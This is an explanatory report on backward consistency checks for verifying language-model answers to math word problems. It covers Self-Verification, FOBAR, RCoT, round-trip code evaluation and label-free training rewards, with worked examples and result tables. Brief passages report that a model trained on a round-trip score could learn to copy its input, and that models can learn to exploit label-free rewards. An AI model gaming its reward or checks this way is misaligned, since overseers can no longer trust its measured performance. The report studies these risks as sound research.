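# Backward consistency checks: verifying a model's answer by reconstructing the question

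## What a backward check is and what it is asked to do

A backward consistency check tests a language model's answer by working from the answer back to the question. In a second pass, a model, often the same one, uses the proposed answer to try to recover a detail stated in the question, such as a number. If the recovered detail matches the original, the answer passes. Since late 2022, researchers have applied these checks mostly to mathematical word problems. The checks are attractive because they can be run without knowing the correct answer.

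A benchmark question comes with a reference answer, the known correct answer against which a program can mark the model's, but most questions that people put to a model, such as an engineer's questions at work, have none. Writing reference answers for a large training set takes a great deal of skilled labour. The question itself is always available, however, and it contains facts that need no marking because the person asking supplied them. In this report, a backward check is any test that starts from a candidate answer (one that a model has proposed and nobody has yet checked) or from its solution, and compares what it implies with the original question.

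### Twelve boxes of pencils

A school buys twelve boxes of 8 pencils each and returns 20 pencils to the shop. How many pencils remain? The right answer is 12 × 8 − 20 = 76.

We check 76 backward by hiding the 8, which becomes the masked condition. The backward question is then how many pencils, x, are in each box if a school buys twelve boxes, returns 20 pencils and has 76 left. The model that answers this, the backward solver, writes 12x − 20 = 76 and gets x = 8. This matches the original number, so 76 passes. A candidate answer of 116 would have failed, because 12x − 20 = 116 gives x ≈ 11.33.

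The answer 116 most likely came from a solver that took "returns" to mean that 20 pencils came back to the school, and so calculated 96 + 20 = 116. If the backward solver, being the same model, makes the same mistake, it writes 12x + 20 = 116 and recovers x = 8 exactly. The wrong answer then passes the check, which is called a false pass. In a false rejection, the check rejects a correct answer. The same misreading can cause this too if it happens only in the backward step.

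| Forward reading of "returns" | Candidate answer | Backward equation | Recovered x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract 20 | 76 (right) | 12x − 20 = 76 | 8 | correct pass |
| add 20 | 116 (wrong) | 12x − 20 = 116 | 11.33 | correct rejection |
| add 20 | 116 (wrong) | 12x + 20 = 116 | 8 | false pass |
| subtract 20 | 76 (right) | 12x + 20 = 76 | 4.67 | false rejection |

The forward pass computes an answer f(c) from the masked condition c, the backward pass applies g to that answer, and the check tests whether g(f(c)) = c. This equation holds whenever g undoes f, even if f is the wrong function.

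How reliable a passing answer is therefore depends on how often the forward and backward solvers make the same mistake on the same question. Suppose each misreads "returns" one time in ten. If the misreadings are independent, 81 answers in 100 are right and pass, and one is wrong and passes, so about 1.2% of the passing answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers before the check. The check also rejects nine right answers. If the backward solver instead misreads exactly when the forward solver does, every answer passes and 10% are still wrong. Real solvers fall somewhere between these cases, and shared misreading is only one of several causes of false passes.

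### Older round trips

The test g(f(c)) = c is much older than language models. Human translators check a translation by putting it back into the original language and comparing the two texts. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, note that Mark Twain did this for humor. In machine translation, "back-translation" came to mean a way of producing training data instead. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had a system translate German text into English and then trained an English-to-German system on the resulting pairs, without comparing any text with an original.

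In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016), Xia, He and colleagues used the comparison in a reward. One model translates an English sentence s into a French sentence s′, and a second model translates s′ back. The total reward is r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂, where r₁ is a language model's score for how natural the French is, and r₂ = log P(s | s′) is the log-probability that the second model assigns to the original sentence. The reward uses no human translations. Xia and colleagues first trained their models on a tenth of their 12 million sentence pairs. After dual learning, the French-to-English model scored 27.50 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a standard system trained on all 12 million pairs scored 27.49. *Dual Learning* (2020), a theoretical study of the method, reports improvement even when the reconstruction is far from perfect.

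Zhu and colleagues used the same idea for images. Their system learns to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without any matched pairs. It trains one mapping, G, from horses to zebras and another, F, from zebras to horses, and penalises the difference between F(G(x)) and x. They call this property cycle consistency. Their experiments show that good results also require another network, which tests whether the generated zebra image could pass for a real photograph. The counterpart in dual learning is r₁, the score for natural French, so both systems check the intermediate output as well as the recovery of the original.

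The closest method to the mathematical checks comes from programming. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) ask a model to describe a piece of code in words and then rewrite the code from that description, and they run unit tests on the result. Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the ordinary score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. To test how much the recovery depended on the description, they replaced it with an empty instruction ("TODO: Implement.") and measured the drop in score. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, did marginally better without its own description.

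Allamanis and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the code when asked to describe it, because the second step could then just copy it. They think this is unlikely in ordinarily trained models, but warn that it can arise naturally if someone trains a model on the round-trip score.

### Three ways back to the question

Recovering a question from a numerical answer is harder than translating a French sentence back into English, because the French sentence keeps nearly everything that was in the English one. Countless questions have the answer 76, so no solver could recover the original question about boxes of pencils from that number alone. Methods for mathematics have dealt with this problem in three ways.

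One way is to supply the rest of the question and ask for a single missing piece, as in the pencil example. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, hide each number in a question in turn and count how often the model recovers it from a given candidate answer. *DuPO*, a later training method, extends the division into known and hidden parts beyond mathematics. Comparing the recovered number with the original is simple, because they either match or don't. But a single number checks only a small part of the question, and it doesn't reveal the misreading of "returns".

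In full reconstruction, the backward solver is given the whole written solution and asked for the whole question. In *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model rebuilds the question from the solution, breaks the original and rebuilt questions into lists of conditions, and compares the lists. If the school returned 20 pencils but the solution adds them, the rebuilt question would probably have the school buying 20 more, and the comparison would expose the mistake, which masking the 8 misses. However, Xue and colleagues assume that a solution is correct if the comparison finds no inconsistency, and a solution that uses all the right conditions but works out 12 × 8 as 86 might well lead to a perfect reconstruction. The comparison also requires a model to judge whether one phrase follows from others, rather than just match two numbers, and the model can misjudge.

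The remaining form substitutes the answer into the constraints of the question and tests whether they hold, without recovering anything: 76 remaining pencils plus the 20 returned make 96, and 96 pencils at 8 to a box fill twelve boxes, as they should. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, have a model write such tests and hand the exact calculation to mathematical software. They acknowledge that an answer can meet every constraint the model tests even if the reasoning behind it is faulty or the answer is incomplete. For example, if a question asks for all numbers whose square is 9, the answer 3 satisfies the equation but leaves out −3.

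### Choosing an answer

The simplest use of a backward check is to pick one answer out of several, but another method does this surprisingly well with little compute.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems when a few worked examples in the prompt lead them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A program can draw each next word at random from the model's probabilities, so repeated runs produce different chains and sometimes different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling many chains and returning the most frequent answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. The rationale is that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when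 their steps differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It requires answers that a program can match against each other, so it suits numbers far better than essays.

Voting fails when more chains agree on one wrong answer than on the right one. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, give the example of a problem that asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. Of 40 sampled chains, 16 reached the right answer, 21, and 24 reached 23, the middle number, so voting returns 23. They then masked the 69 and supplied each candidate answer in turn. All ten backward chains given 21 recovered 69, while all ten given 23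 arrived at 75. Scoring the candidates this way and returning the highest-scoring one is called reranking, and it requires no training.

A backward check could correct some of the errors that voting makes. Jiang and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of samples, voting improved almost no further, yet in about 60% of the questions it got wrong, at least one chain had reached the correct answer. Reranking can't fix the other 40%, because the correct answer is not among the candidates. Xue and colleagues and Zou and colleagues also use a failed check to make the model revise its solution.

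### Filtering data and rewarding training

A check can also decide what goes into a training set. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a generator that reverses existing problems, much as the pencil problem became a search for x, to produce new problems whose answers are known by construction. The new problems may still be defective, so a second model tries to solve each one and flags it if it has no unique answer or if its wording reveals the hidden value. A problem is kept only if the solution equals that value. Here, a match is evidence that the question is sound. Other researchers filter solutions instead, in which case false rejections make the training set smaller and perhaps easier, while false passes add wrong solutions to it.

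The most demanding use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. With reference answers the score is simple, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A label-free reward does without them. Many of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of responses with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and each response receives an advantage

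Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

If two responses out of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to 2.65. So when a faulty check passes a single wrong response, that response is reinforced more strongly than either of two correct ones would be. If all eight pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

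Majority voting is the alternative here too. *TTRL* (2025) treats the most frequent answer as the reference answer and rewards agreement with it. *JURY-RL* (2026) lists problems with label-free rewards, including false positives, models learning to exploit the reward, training collapse and, with voting, reinforcement of a false consensus. Still, wrong labels do less harm than one would expect. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the training updates that voting and reference answers produce on the same responses, for five models, and found that in expectation they point in the same direction. Errors specific to single questions largely cancel out across a batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by one rule applied to every question did not.

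That result applies directly to the pencil example. If a backward solver occasionally makes an arithmetic mistake, its errors would be scattered, and training could probably tolerate many of them. But a solver that reads "returns" as "adds" wherever the word occurs would reward the same mistake on question after question.

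## Solving for a masked number: Self-Verification and FOBAR

A systematic mistake does less damage when a check only picks one answer from a few samples, because nobody trains a model on the result. Weng and colleagues used masked numbers to pick answers in Self-Verification, a method they tested on OpenAI's models in November and December 2022. FOBAR, which followed in August 2023, kept the masked numbers but replaced a step that had caused errors and added the majority vote to the score. The models in both sets of experiments are now obsolete, so the scores below are only of historical interest. The two procedures are still the clearest examples of how a masked-number check works, and later researchers have used the same kind of question to test backward ability and, in *DuPO*, as a training reward.

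### From a question to a statement

Self-Verification first uses ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to sample five solutions, which may contain between one and five different candidate answers. For each candidate, a second prompt has the model merge the question and the answer into a declarative sentence, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". This sentence is added to the facts of the original question as another condition. Weng and colleagues then test the resulting text, which contains only statements, in one of two ways.

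In True-False Item Verification, the model reads the whole text and judges whether it is correct. The candidate's score is the number of times the model answers "True" across repeated samples. The method works for any kind of question, including ones without numbers.

Condition Mask Verification, used for arithmetic, is the masked-number test from the pencil example. A candidate answer scores a point each time the model recovers the hidden number, X.

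One of their examples shows why masking a number might work better than asking whether the answer is true or false. Tim's lemonade needs one cup of lemon juice per gallon, and six lemons yield one cup. He is making four gallons, plus an extra one that is twice as tart, so he needs 4 × 6 + 2 × 6 = 36 lemons. When the model was asked whether 36 was correct, it solved the problem again from the start. It doubled the 24 lemons for the first four gallons instead of the 6 for a single gallon, got 48 for the extra gallon, and rejected the right answer. When the one cup of juice was replaced with X, the model wrote 24X + 12X = 36 and found X = 1. Solving for X requires the model to use the candidate answer, which it can ignore until the end of a true-or-false check. Masking generally gave better results across the arithmetic datasets.

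### Why every number takes a turn

Masking only one number would take less computation, but some numbers have nothing to do with the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The question asks what she earned at the weekend, and the right answer is 13 × (10 + 3) = $169. If the program masks the 9, the backward question doesn't determine the masked number, since Dana could have worked any number of hours on Friday and still earned $169 at the weekend. A check that masked only this number would give the right answer no points.

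So the program masks each number in turn and adds up the points. For a question with conditions f₁, …, f_R and a candidate answer y, the score is

Score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[the model's p-th answer, with fᵣ masked and y supplied, equals fᵣ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and p runs over P repeated samples. (The published formula attaches this expression to the True-False test, apparently by a slip.) The candidate with the highest score wins. In the main experiments P was 10. The answer 169 scored 0 with Friday's hours masked, 8 with Saturday's, and 19 altogether. With four numbers and ten attempts at each, the maximum is 40, so a correct answer can lose more than half of the available points. Only the comparison with other candidates means anything.

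The repeated samples break ties, which are common if the model tries each number only once, and give the backward solver a chance to recover from its own mistakes. In another example, four players score a total of 251 points. Naomi has 68, Brianna 85 and Jojo 54, and Yuri has X more than half of Naomi's score. The right value is X = 251 − 68 − 85 − 54 − 34 = 10. The model left out the 34 points that are half of Naomi's score, also subtracted incorrectly, and answered 94. With only this attempt, the check would have rejected the candidate answer of 251, which was correct.

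Weng and colleagues found that masking several numbers usually worked better than masking one, and that both worked better than a single chain of thought. But masking more numbers can't help if the model misreads the question the same way when solving and checking. In the pencil example, a model given the wrong answer 116 would recover the 20 as easily as the 8.

### What Self-Verification gained

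Weng and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using code-davinci-001 (a version of GPT-3) and the stronger code-davinci-002. Five of the datasets contain arithmetic word problems, from very simple ones (SingleEq, AddSub) to multi-step ones (GSM8K). AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other two test common sense and reasoning about dates. The table gives the percentage of questions that code-davinci-002 answered correctly. In the last column, the method reranks only the two answers with the most votes.

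| Dataset | Single chain | Self-Verification | Majority voting | Voting, then Self-Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.81 | 65.14 | 78.00 | 78.32 |
| SingleEq | 91.01 | 93.40 | 96.78 | 96.85 |
| AddSub | 82.78 | 86.33 | 91.64 | 92.03 |
| MultiArith | 96.13 | 99.15 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVAMP | 75.87 | 76.99 | 86.77 | 86.94 |
| AQuA | 45.30 | 47.95 | 52.01 | 52.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.42 | 77.83 | 81.43 | 81.53 |
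| Date Understanding | 65.43 | 66.57 | 71.58 | 71.89 |

Self-Verification gained 2.33 points on average over a single chain, but that is a weak baseline for a method that samples five solutions and checks each many times. On GSM8K, majority voting gained 17 points, compared with four for Self-Verification. Some of that difference may come from the number of samples, since voting in its original form used 40 rather than five. The last two columns give a fairer test of the backward check itself because both start from the same votes, and the average gain there is 0.2 points.

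With the weaker code-davinci-001, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on most datasets. The exception was AQuA, where accuracy rose from 18.90% to 27.04%, but the starting figure was slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, since each question has five options.

A separate analysis covers only the questions where the choice matters, which are those whose samples contained both a right answer and at least one wrong one. GSM8K had 601 of these, with an average of 2.8 different answers each. A random choice would be right 35.7% of the time, the model's single most likely chain was right 53.4% of the time, and the backward check picked the right answer 58.9% of the time. The check improved accuracy much more on MultiArith, where it was right in 89.0% of 73 cases against 71.2% for the single chain, and hardly helped on AQuA (51.2% against 50.3%). The backward question is itself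 a reasoning problem, and the check seems to be most accurate on problems the model can already solve easily.

Weng and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 0.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and found that self-verification helped larger models more and that small models were hard to improve. They call self-verification an emergent property of large models, but a simpler explanation is enough. A model that often fails to solve word problems will also often fail to solve for X, so its verification scores will be mostly noise.

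### A template instead of a rewrite

A language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement, and in doing so it can change the problem. Jiang and colleagues, who developed FOBAR (short for forward-backward reasoning), give an example. In a class of 50 students, 10 like to bake, 5 like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. The question is how many like video games, if twice as many like music as basketball. Ten like music, so the answer is 25.

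With the 50 masked and the correct answer supplied, Self-Verification's rewritten text included the statements that the number who like video games is twice the number who prefer basketball, and that this number is 25. Twice 5 is 10, so the text contradicts itself, and it also omits the condition about music. No solver, however good at algebra, could reliably recover the 50 from this text.

FOBAR replaces the masked number with x, leaves the rest of the question unchanged, and appends a template sentence that begins "If we know the answer to the above question is 25" and asks for the value of the unknown variable x. The solver can now write x − 10 − 5 − 10 = 25 and get 50. Using a template saves one model call per candidate and removes one step where an error could make a correct answer fail the check.

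Like Self-Verification, FOBAR masks all the numbers, including irrelevant ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that these do little harm, since an irrelevant number probably can't be recovered from any candidate answer and so favours none of them. That is true for Dana's Friday hours as long as the backward solver doesn't count Friday as part of the weekend. Suppose it does, and the forward solver made the same mistake in some of its chains. The wrong answer is then 13 × 22 = $286, and the equation 13(x + 10 + 3) = 286 gives x = 9, the masked number. The wrong answer can now recover all four numbers, while the right answer, under the correct reading, recovers only three, so the irrelevant number gives the wrong answer an extra point.

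### Combining votes with recovered numbers

Self-Verification discards the vote counts once it has its candidates. FOBAR keeps them, on the reasoning that a correct answer should both attract many forward chains and lead many backward chains to the masked numbers. The forward probability of a candidate A is its share of the votes among M_F sampled chains:

P_F(A) = (number of forward chains that end in A) / M_F.

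For the backward direction, let Z(A) be the number of backward chains that recover their masked number exactly, summed over all the masked numbers. With n different candidates,

P_B(A) = (Z(A) + ε) / (ΣZ + nε),

where ΣZ is the total for all candidates and ε = 10⁻⁸ only prevents division by zero. The combined probability is

P(A) ∝ P_F(A)^α × P_B(A)^(1−α),

scaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the formula reduces to majority voting, and at α = 0 only the backward chains count. Jiang and colleagues set α = 0.5, which makes P(A) proportional to the square root of P_F × P_B, the geometric mean.

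Suppose five of ten forward chains answer A, three answer B and two answer C, and the backward chains recover the masked numbers twice when given A, six times when given B and never when given C.

| Candidate | Forward votes | P_F | Backward hits | P_B | √(P_F × P_B) | Combined P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.43 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.474 | 0.57 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

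Voting would return A. FOBAR returns B, and would for any α below about 0.68. C scores zero despite its two votes, because a geometric mean is zero when the score in either direction is zero. An arithmetic mean would also choose B, at 0.525, but would give C 0.1. In practice, the choice of mean made little difference, and average accuracy barely changed over a wide range of α.

P_B is a candidate's share of the hits, so it measures how the candidate compares with the others, not how many hits it got. If three candidates are all wrong and one recovers a single number by luck, its P_B is practically 1. A lone candidate gets a probability of 1 even if it recovers nothing. This doesn't matter in reranking, which must return one of the candidates anyway, but accepting or rejecting answers would require the raw number of hits and a threshold for how many are enough.

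The forward votes can also keep an answer ahead when it scores lower on the backward chains. One question asks how much money Joan found if she had 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts. The reference answer is 1.9, in dollars. Of the forward chains, 70% gave 1.9 and 30% gave 190, but 190 scored slightly higher on the backward chains, 0.57 to 0.43. Since 190 is the right amount in cents, a solver working in cents can recover the 4 dimes from it. Recovering the masked number therefore can't show whether the answer should be in dollars or cents. The combined score was 0.57 for 1.9 and 0.43 for 190, so the forward votes determined the result.

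### FOBAR's results

Jiang and colleagues (Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, August 2024) tested three OpenAI models on the six mathematical datasets that Weng and colleagues had used. They sampled 40 forward chains per question with text-davinci-003 and 10 with each of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, plus eight backward chains for each masked number. Self-Verification got as many chains in each direction as FOBAR and was applied to the top two answers from the vote. They ran each test with two prompts, one containing the standard worked examples and the other containing more complex examples with longer solutions. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets, in percent.

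| Method | text-davinci-003, standard | text-davinci-003, complex | GPT-3.5-Turbo, standard | GPT-3.5-Turbo, complex | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 76.6 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Majority voting | 81.4 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Self-Verification | 75.8 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| Backward reasoning alone | 82.1 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
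| FOBAR | 83.5 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 91.9 |

FOBAR has the highest average in every column, but its lead over majority voting shrinks from about two points with text-davinci-003 to one with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.3 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 lead is very weak evidence that FOBAR helps. On GSM8K with the complex prompt, GPT-4 went from 96.2% to 96.4%, a difference of two or three questions out of 1,319, and Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. The gains were also uneven across datasets. With text-davinci-003 and the standard prompt, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.8% on SVAMP but didn't change on AQuA, where FOBAR scored exactly the same as voting in five of the six comparisons.

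Self-Verification is less accurate than majority voting in all six columns and less accurate than a single chain in three of them, although Weng and colleagues had found a small gain when they reranked the top two answers from a vote. On GSM8K with text-davinci-003 and the complex prompt, it scored 72.0%, compared with 79.1% for majority voting. The exact size of the gap is not very reliable, because the two studies used different models and a rival's version of a method rarely gets as much care as the original.

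Backward reasoning alone also discards the votes and still beats voting in five of the six columns, so discarding them can't be the whole explanation. Those two rows differ mainly in the template and the restriction to two candidates. The rewriting step is therefore the most likely cause, which suggests that the wording of a backward question can matter more than the idea behind it.

Averaged over the six datasets, the models recovered masked numbers about twice as often from correct candidates as from wrong ones. This difference is enough to rank candidates when the program adds up the results of eight chains for each of three or four masked numbers. But a check that relied on a single recovery would let many wrong answers through.

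With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the complex prompt, majority voting got 505 questions wrong, and 294 of those had the correct answer among the candidates. FOBAR reduced such failures to 240, removing just under a fifth of the errors that a perfect chooser would have removed. Jiang and colleagues describe this as correcting 54 of the 294, but 54 is a net figure. A reranker can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and on one of the simpler datasets, failures with the correct answer among the candidates rose from 14 to 15.

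The same approach can be adapted to words. One task is to join the last letters of "Whitney Erika Tj Benito", which gives "yajo". Jiang and colleagues mask "Erika", give the model the candidate answer, and ask it to choose between "Erika" and "Dqhjz", which is "Erika" with each letter moved back one place in the alphabet. If the candidate's second letter is "a", the model should choose "Erika". With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the standard prompt, FOBAR raised accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 82.6%, and on questions about dates from 65.6% to 66.4%. Jiang and colleagues had no good way to decide which word to mask in common-sense questions.

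### The price of a recovered number

Counting each sampled chain as one model call, FOBAR needs

M_F + (number of candidates) × (numbers in the question) × 8

calls per question. GSM8K questions contain 3.8 numbers on average. With three candidates, the backward part comes to about 91 calls, on top of the 10 forward calls that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 used, so FOBAR costs about ten times as much as the vote it improves on. When all the forward chains agree, there is only one candidate, and one can skip the backward calls without changing the result. Weng and colleagues found that even two backward samples per number gave some improvement over a single chain, and that the returns had begun to flatten by ten.

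Voting's accuracy levels off, so giving it 100 calls instead of 10 would not have closed the gap. A harder objection is that, in Jiang and colleagues' results table, one chain from GPT-4 averaged 90.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the full procedure. Calls to the two models didn't cost the same, but for anyone with access to GPT-4, switching to it was a simpler way to raise accuracy than adding a backward check to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

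Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, came to a similar conclusion with newer models. They tested rules that let a second model overturn the first one's vote. When they paired the weakest of their three models with a stronger one, the combination was always less accurate than a plain vote over the stronger model's eight responses. They did not test backward checks, but they recommend comparing against the best available model on its own, and neither Self-Verification nor FOBAR was tested that way.

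### What has changed since

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists January 2024 as the latest shutdown date for the code-davinci models and text-davinci-003, and October 23, 2026 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 already scored above 96% on GSM8K, so a check has almost no errors to correct there. Zou and colleagues now test their check on competition problems, such as those from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

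*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) later tested Self-Verification with a better model, GPT-4o, which both solved the problems and checked the solutions. Each check accepted or rejected a single solution instead of ranking several. On GSM8K, the masked-number check judged 95% of solutions correctly, compared with 93% for a prompt that simply asked the model to verify the solution. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 82% and 75%. The check's precision on MATH was 0.80 and its recall 0.88, meaning that one in five of the solutions it accepted was wrong and that it rejected 12% of the right ones. So the backward question gives the model information that a direct request to check doesn't, at least in mathematics. On two sets of logic problems, the check scored 74% and 75%, no better than the plain prompt.

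Majority voting, the method that FOBAR set out to improve, has also become less useful. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on recent models the gains from voting level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

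This is a problem for a formula that multiplies vote shares by backward hits. Suppose that in the earlier example the wrong answer A had eight votes and the right answer B only two, with backward hits still at two for A and six for B. The square roots would then be 0.447 for A and 0.387 for B, so A would win. The backward evidence no longer outweighs the agreement among the mistaken chains. Lowering α would fix this case, but it would also give the backward solver more weight everywhere else.

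There may also be fewer errors that reranking can correct. Ma and Zhang sampled 16 responses per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%), compared with 58% in FOBAR's failure counts. The questions and sample sizes differ, so this doesn't establish a trend. Still, even a perfect reranker would have added only about nine points. In a related experiment, they had the model judge each of the five leading answers four times, and replaced the majority answer only if every judgment rejected it and accepted the same alternative. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

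Programs that the model wrote and a computer executed did better, because they could produce answers that none of the 16 responses contained. With a rule that replaced the voted answer only if at least six of eight programs agreed on a different one, they corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

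## Rebuilding the whole problem from a solution: RCoT

Reranking, too, can only return an answer that the model has already produced. Self-Verification and FOBAR also give no hint of where a rejected answer went wrong. RCoT (reversing chain-of-thought), which Xue and colleagues introduced in May 2023, is meant to provide one. The model rebuilds the problem from its own solution, compares the rebuilt version with the original, and uses the differences to revise the solution.

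### Answering a slightly different problem

RCoT looks for three kinds of mistake, and the paper has an example of each from ChatGPT.

- **An overlooked condition.** Mary has two potted plants on each of 40 window ledges and has just received 18 more. She will give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40 and left out the 18 new plants, so it missed the right answer, 58.
- **An invented condition**, which Xue and colleagues call a hallucination. A truck carries boxes that weigh 15 pounds each over a bridge with a weight limit. ChatGPT added a pound per box for the packaging and arrived at 77 boxes instead of 83.
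- **A misread question.** A mailman brings 4 pieces of junk mail to each house, with 12 houses in each of 81 blocks. The question asks how many pieces he delivers per block, which is 48. ChatGPT gave the total for all the blocks, 3,888.

In each case, the solution would be correct for a slightly different problem. If the model can reconstruct that problem from the solution, comparing it with the original should reveal the mistake.

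### From 14 stacks to 9

ChatGPT was asked how many stacks of 8 Lana can make from 72 nickels. It used stacks of 5 instead, calculated 72 / 5 = 14.4, and rounded down to 14.

RCoT first gives the model this solution without the original problem and asks for "the concrete prompt (problem) that can generate this answer". ChatGPT wrote that Lana has 72 extra nickels, wants to stack them in piles of 5, and needs to know how many stacks she can make. A second prompt has the model split both problems into lists of conditions:

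| Original problem | Rebuilt problem |
|---|---|
| Lana had 72 extra nickels | Lana has 72 extra nickels |
| She put them into stacks with 8 in each | She wants to stack them in piles of 5 |

The model then takes one condition at a time and judges whether it follows mathematically from the other list. An original condition that doesn't follow from the rebuilt list counts as overlooked, and a rebuilt condition that doesn't follow from the original list counts as invented. The stacks of 8 fail in one direction and the piles of 5 in the other, so a single slip produces two entries. A last comparison asks whether both problems want the same thing in the end, which here they do. With m original and n rebuilt conditions, this takes m + n + 1 judgments. (The paper gives the number of condition comparisons as mn, but its prompt tests each condition against the whole of the other list.)

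If the comparisons show no overlooked or invented conditions, RCoT keeps the original answer. Otherwise, it sends the model a list of those conditions, with the reasons the model gave during the comparison, and asks it to revise its answer. ChatGPT then calculated 72 / 8 = 9.

A masked-number check would probably have rejected 14 as well, because 14 stacks of 8 need 112 nickels. But a failed match wouldn't have shown the model that it had used 5 instead of 8.

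The comparison can wrongly flag facts that don't affect the answer. In another of the paper's examples, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles and splits the eggs into groups of 3. A correct solution needs only the eggs, so the rebuilt problem may leave out the bananas and marbles, and the comparison could report them as overlooked. The prompt used to make the lists is meant to prevent this by limiting them to conditions that matter to the calculation. But the model still has to decide which conditions matter, and it got that wrong with Mary's 18 plants.

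### Gains over a single chain

Xue and colleagues tested RCoT with ChatGPT and with LLaMA-13B-Chat, a much weaker open model. They used seven datasets and drew three random samples of 256 questions from most of them. The table shows percent accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples. "Double-check" means the model was only told to double-check every answer.

| Dataset | ChatGPT, single chain | ChatGPT, double-check | ChatGPT, RCoT | LLaMA, single chain | LLaMA, RCoT |
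|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 42.7 | 55.5 | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| AddSub | 85.2 | 85.6 | 87.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| Date | 66.7 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| SingleEq | 90.3 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| ASDiv | 84.3 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| SVAMP | 76.7 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 38.6 | 41.1 |

RCoT improved every score, by 2.8 points on average for ChatGPT and 2.2 for LLaMA. In a sample of 256 questions, a gain of three points is about eight more correct answers. The absolute scores are dated. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, lists 81.55% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B with no correction, about the same as ChatGPT's score with RCoT.

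Majority voting is again the harder baseline to beat. One run of RCoT used 1,831 tokens per problem, about as many as ten sampled chains. A vote over 30 chains used three times as many tokens and averaged 83.5% across the seven datasets, against 79.4% for RCoT, which was ahead only on GSM8K (82.0% to 81.6%). Xue and colleagues didn't report a vote over ten chains, which would have been the fair comparison for a single run. They also combined the two methods by running RCoT three times per problem, which reached 84.5%, one point better than the 30-chain vote with about the same number of tokens. Two thirds of the improvement from one run to three came from AQuA and Date, the two multiple-choice sets, where they suspect that repeated guessing raises accuracy even when the reasoning is wrong.

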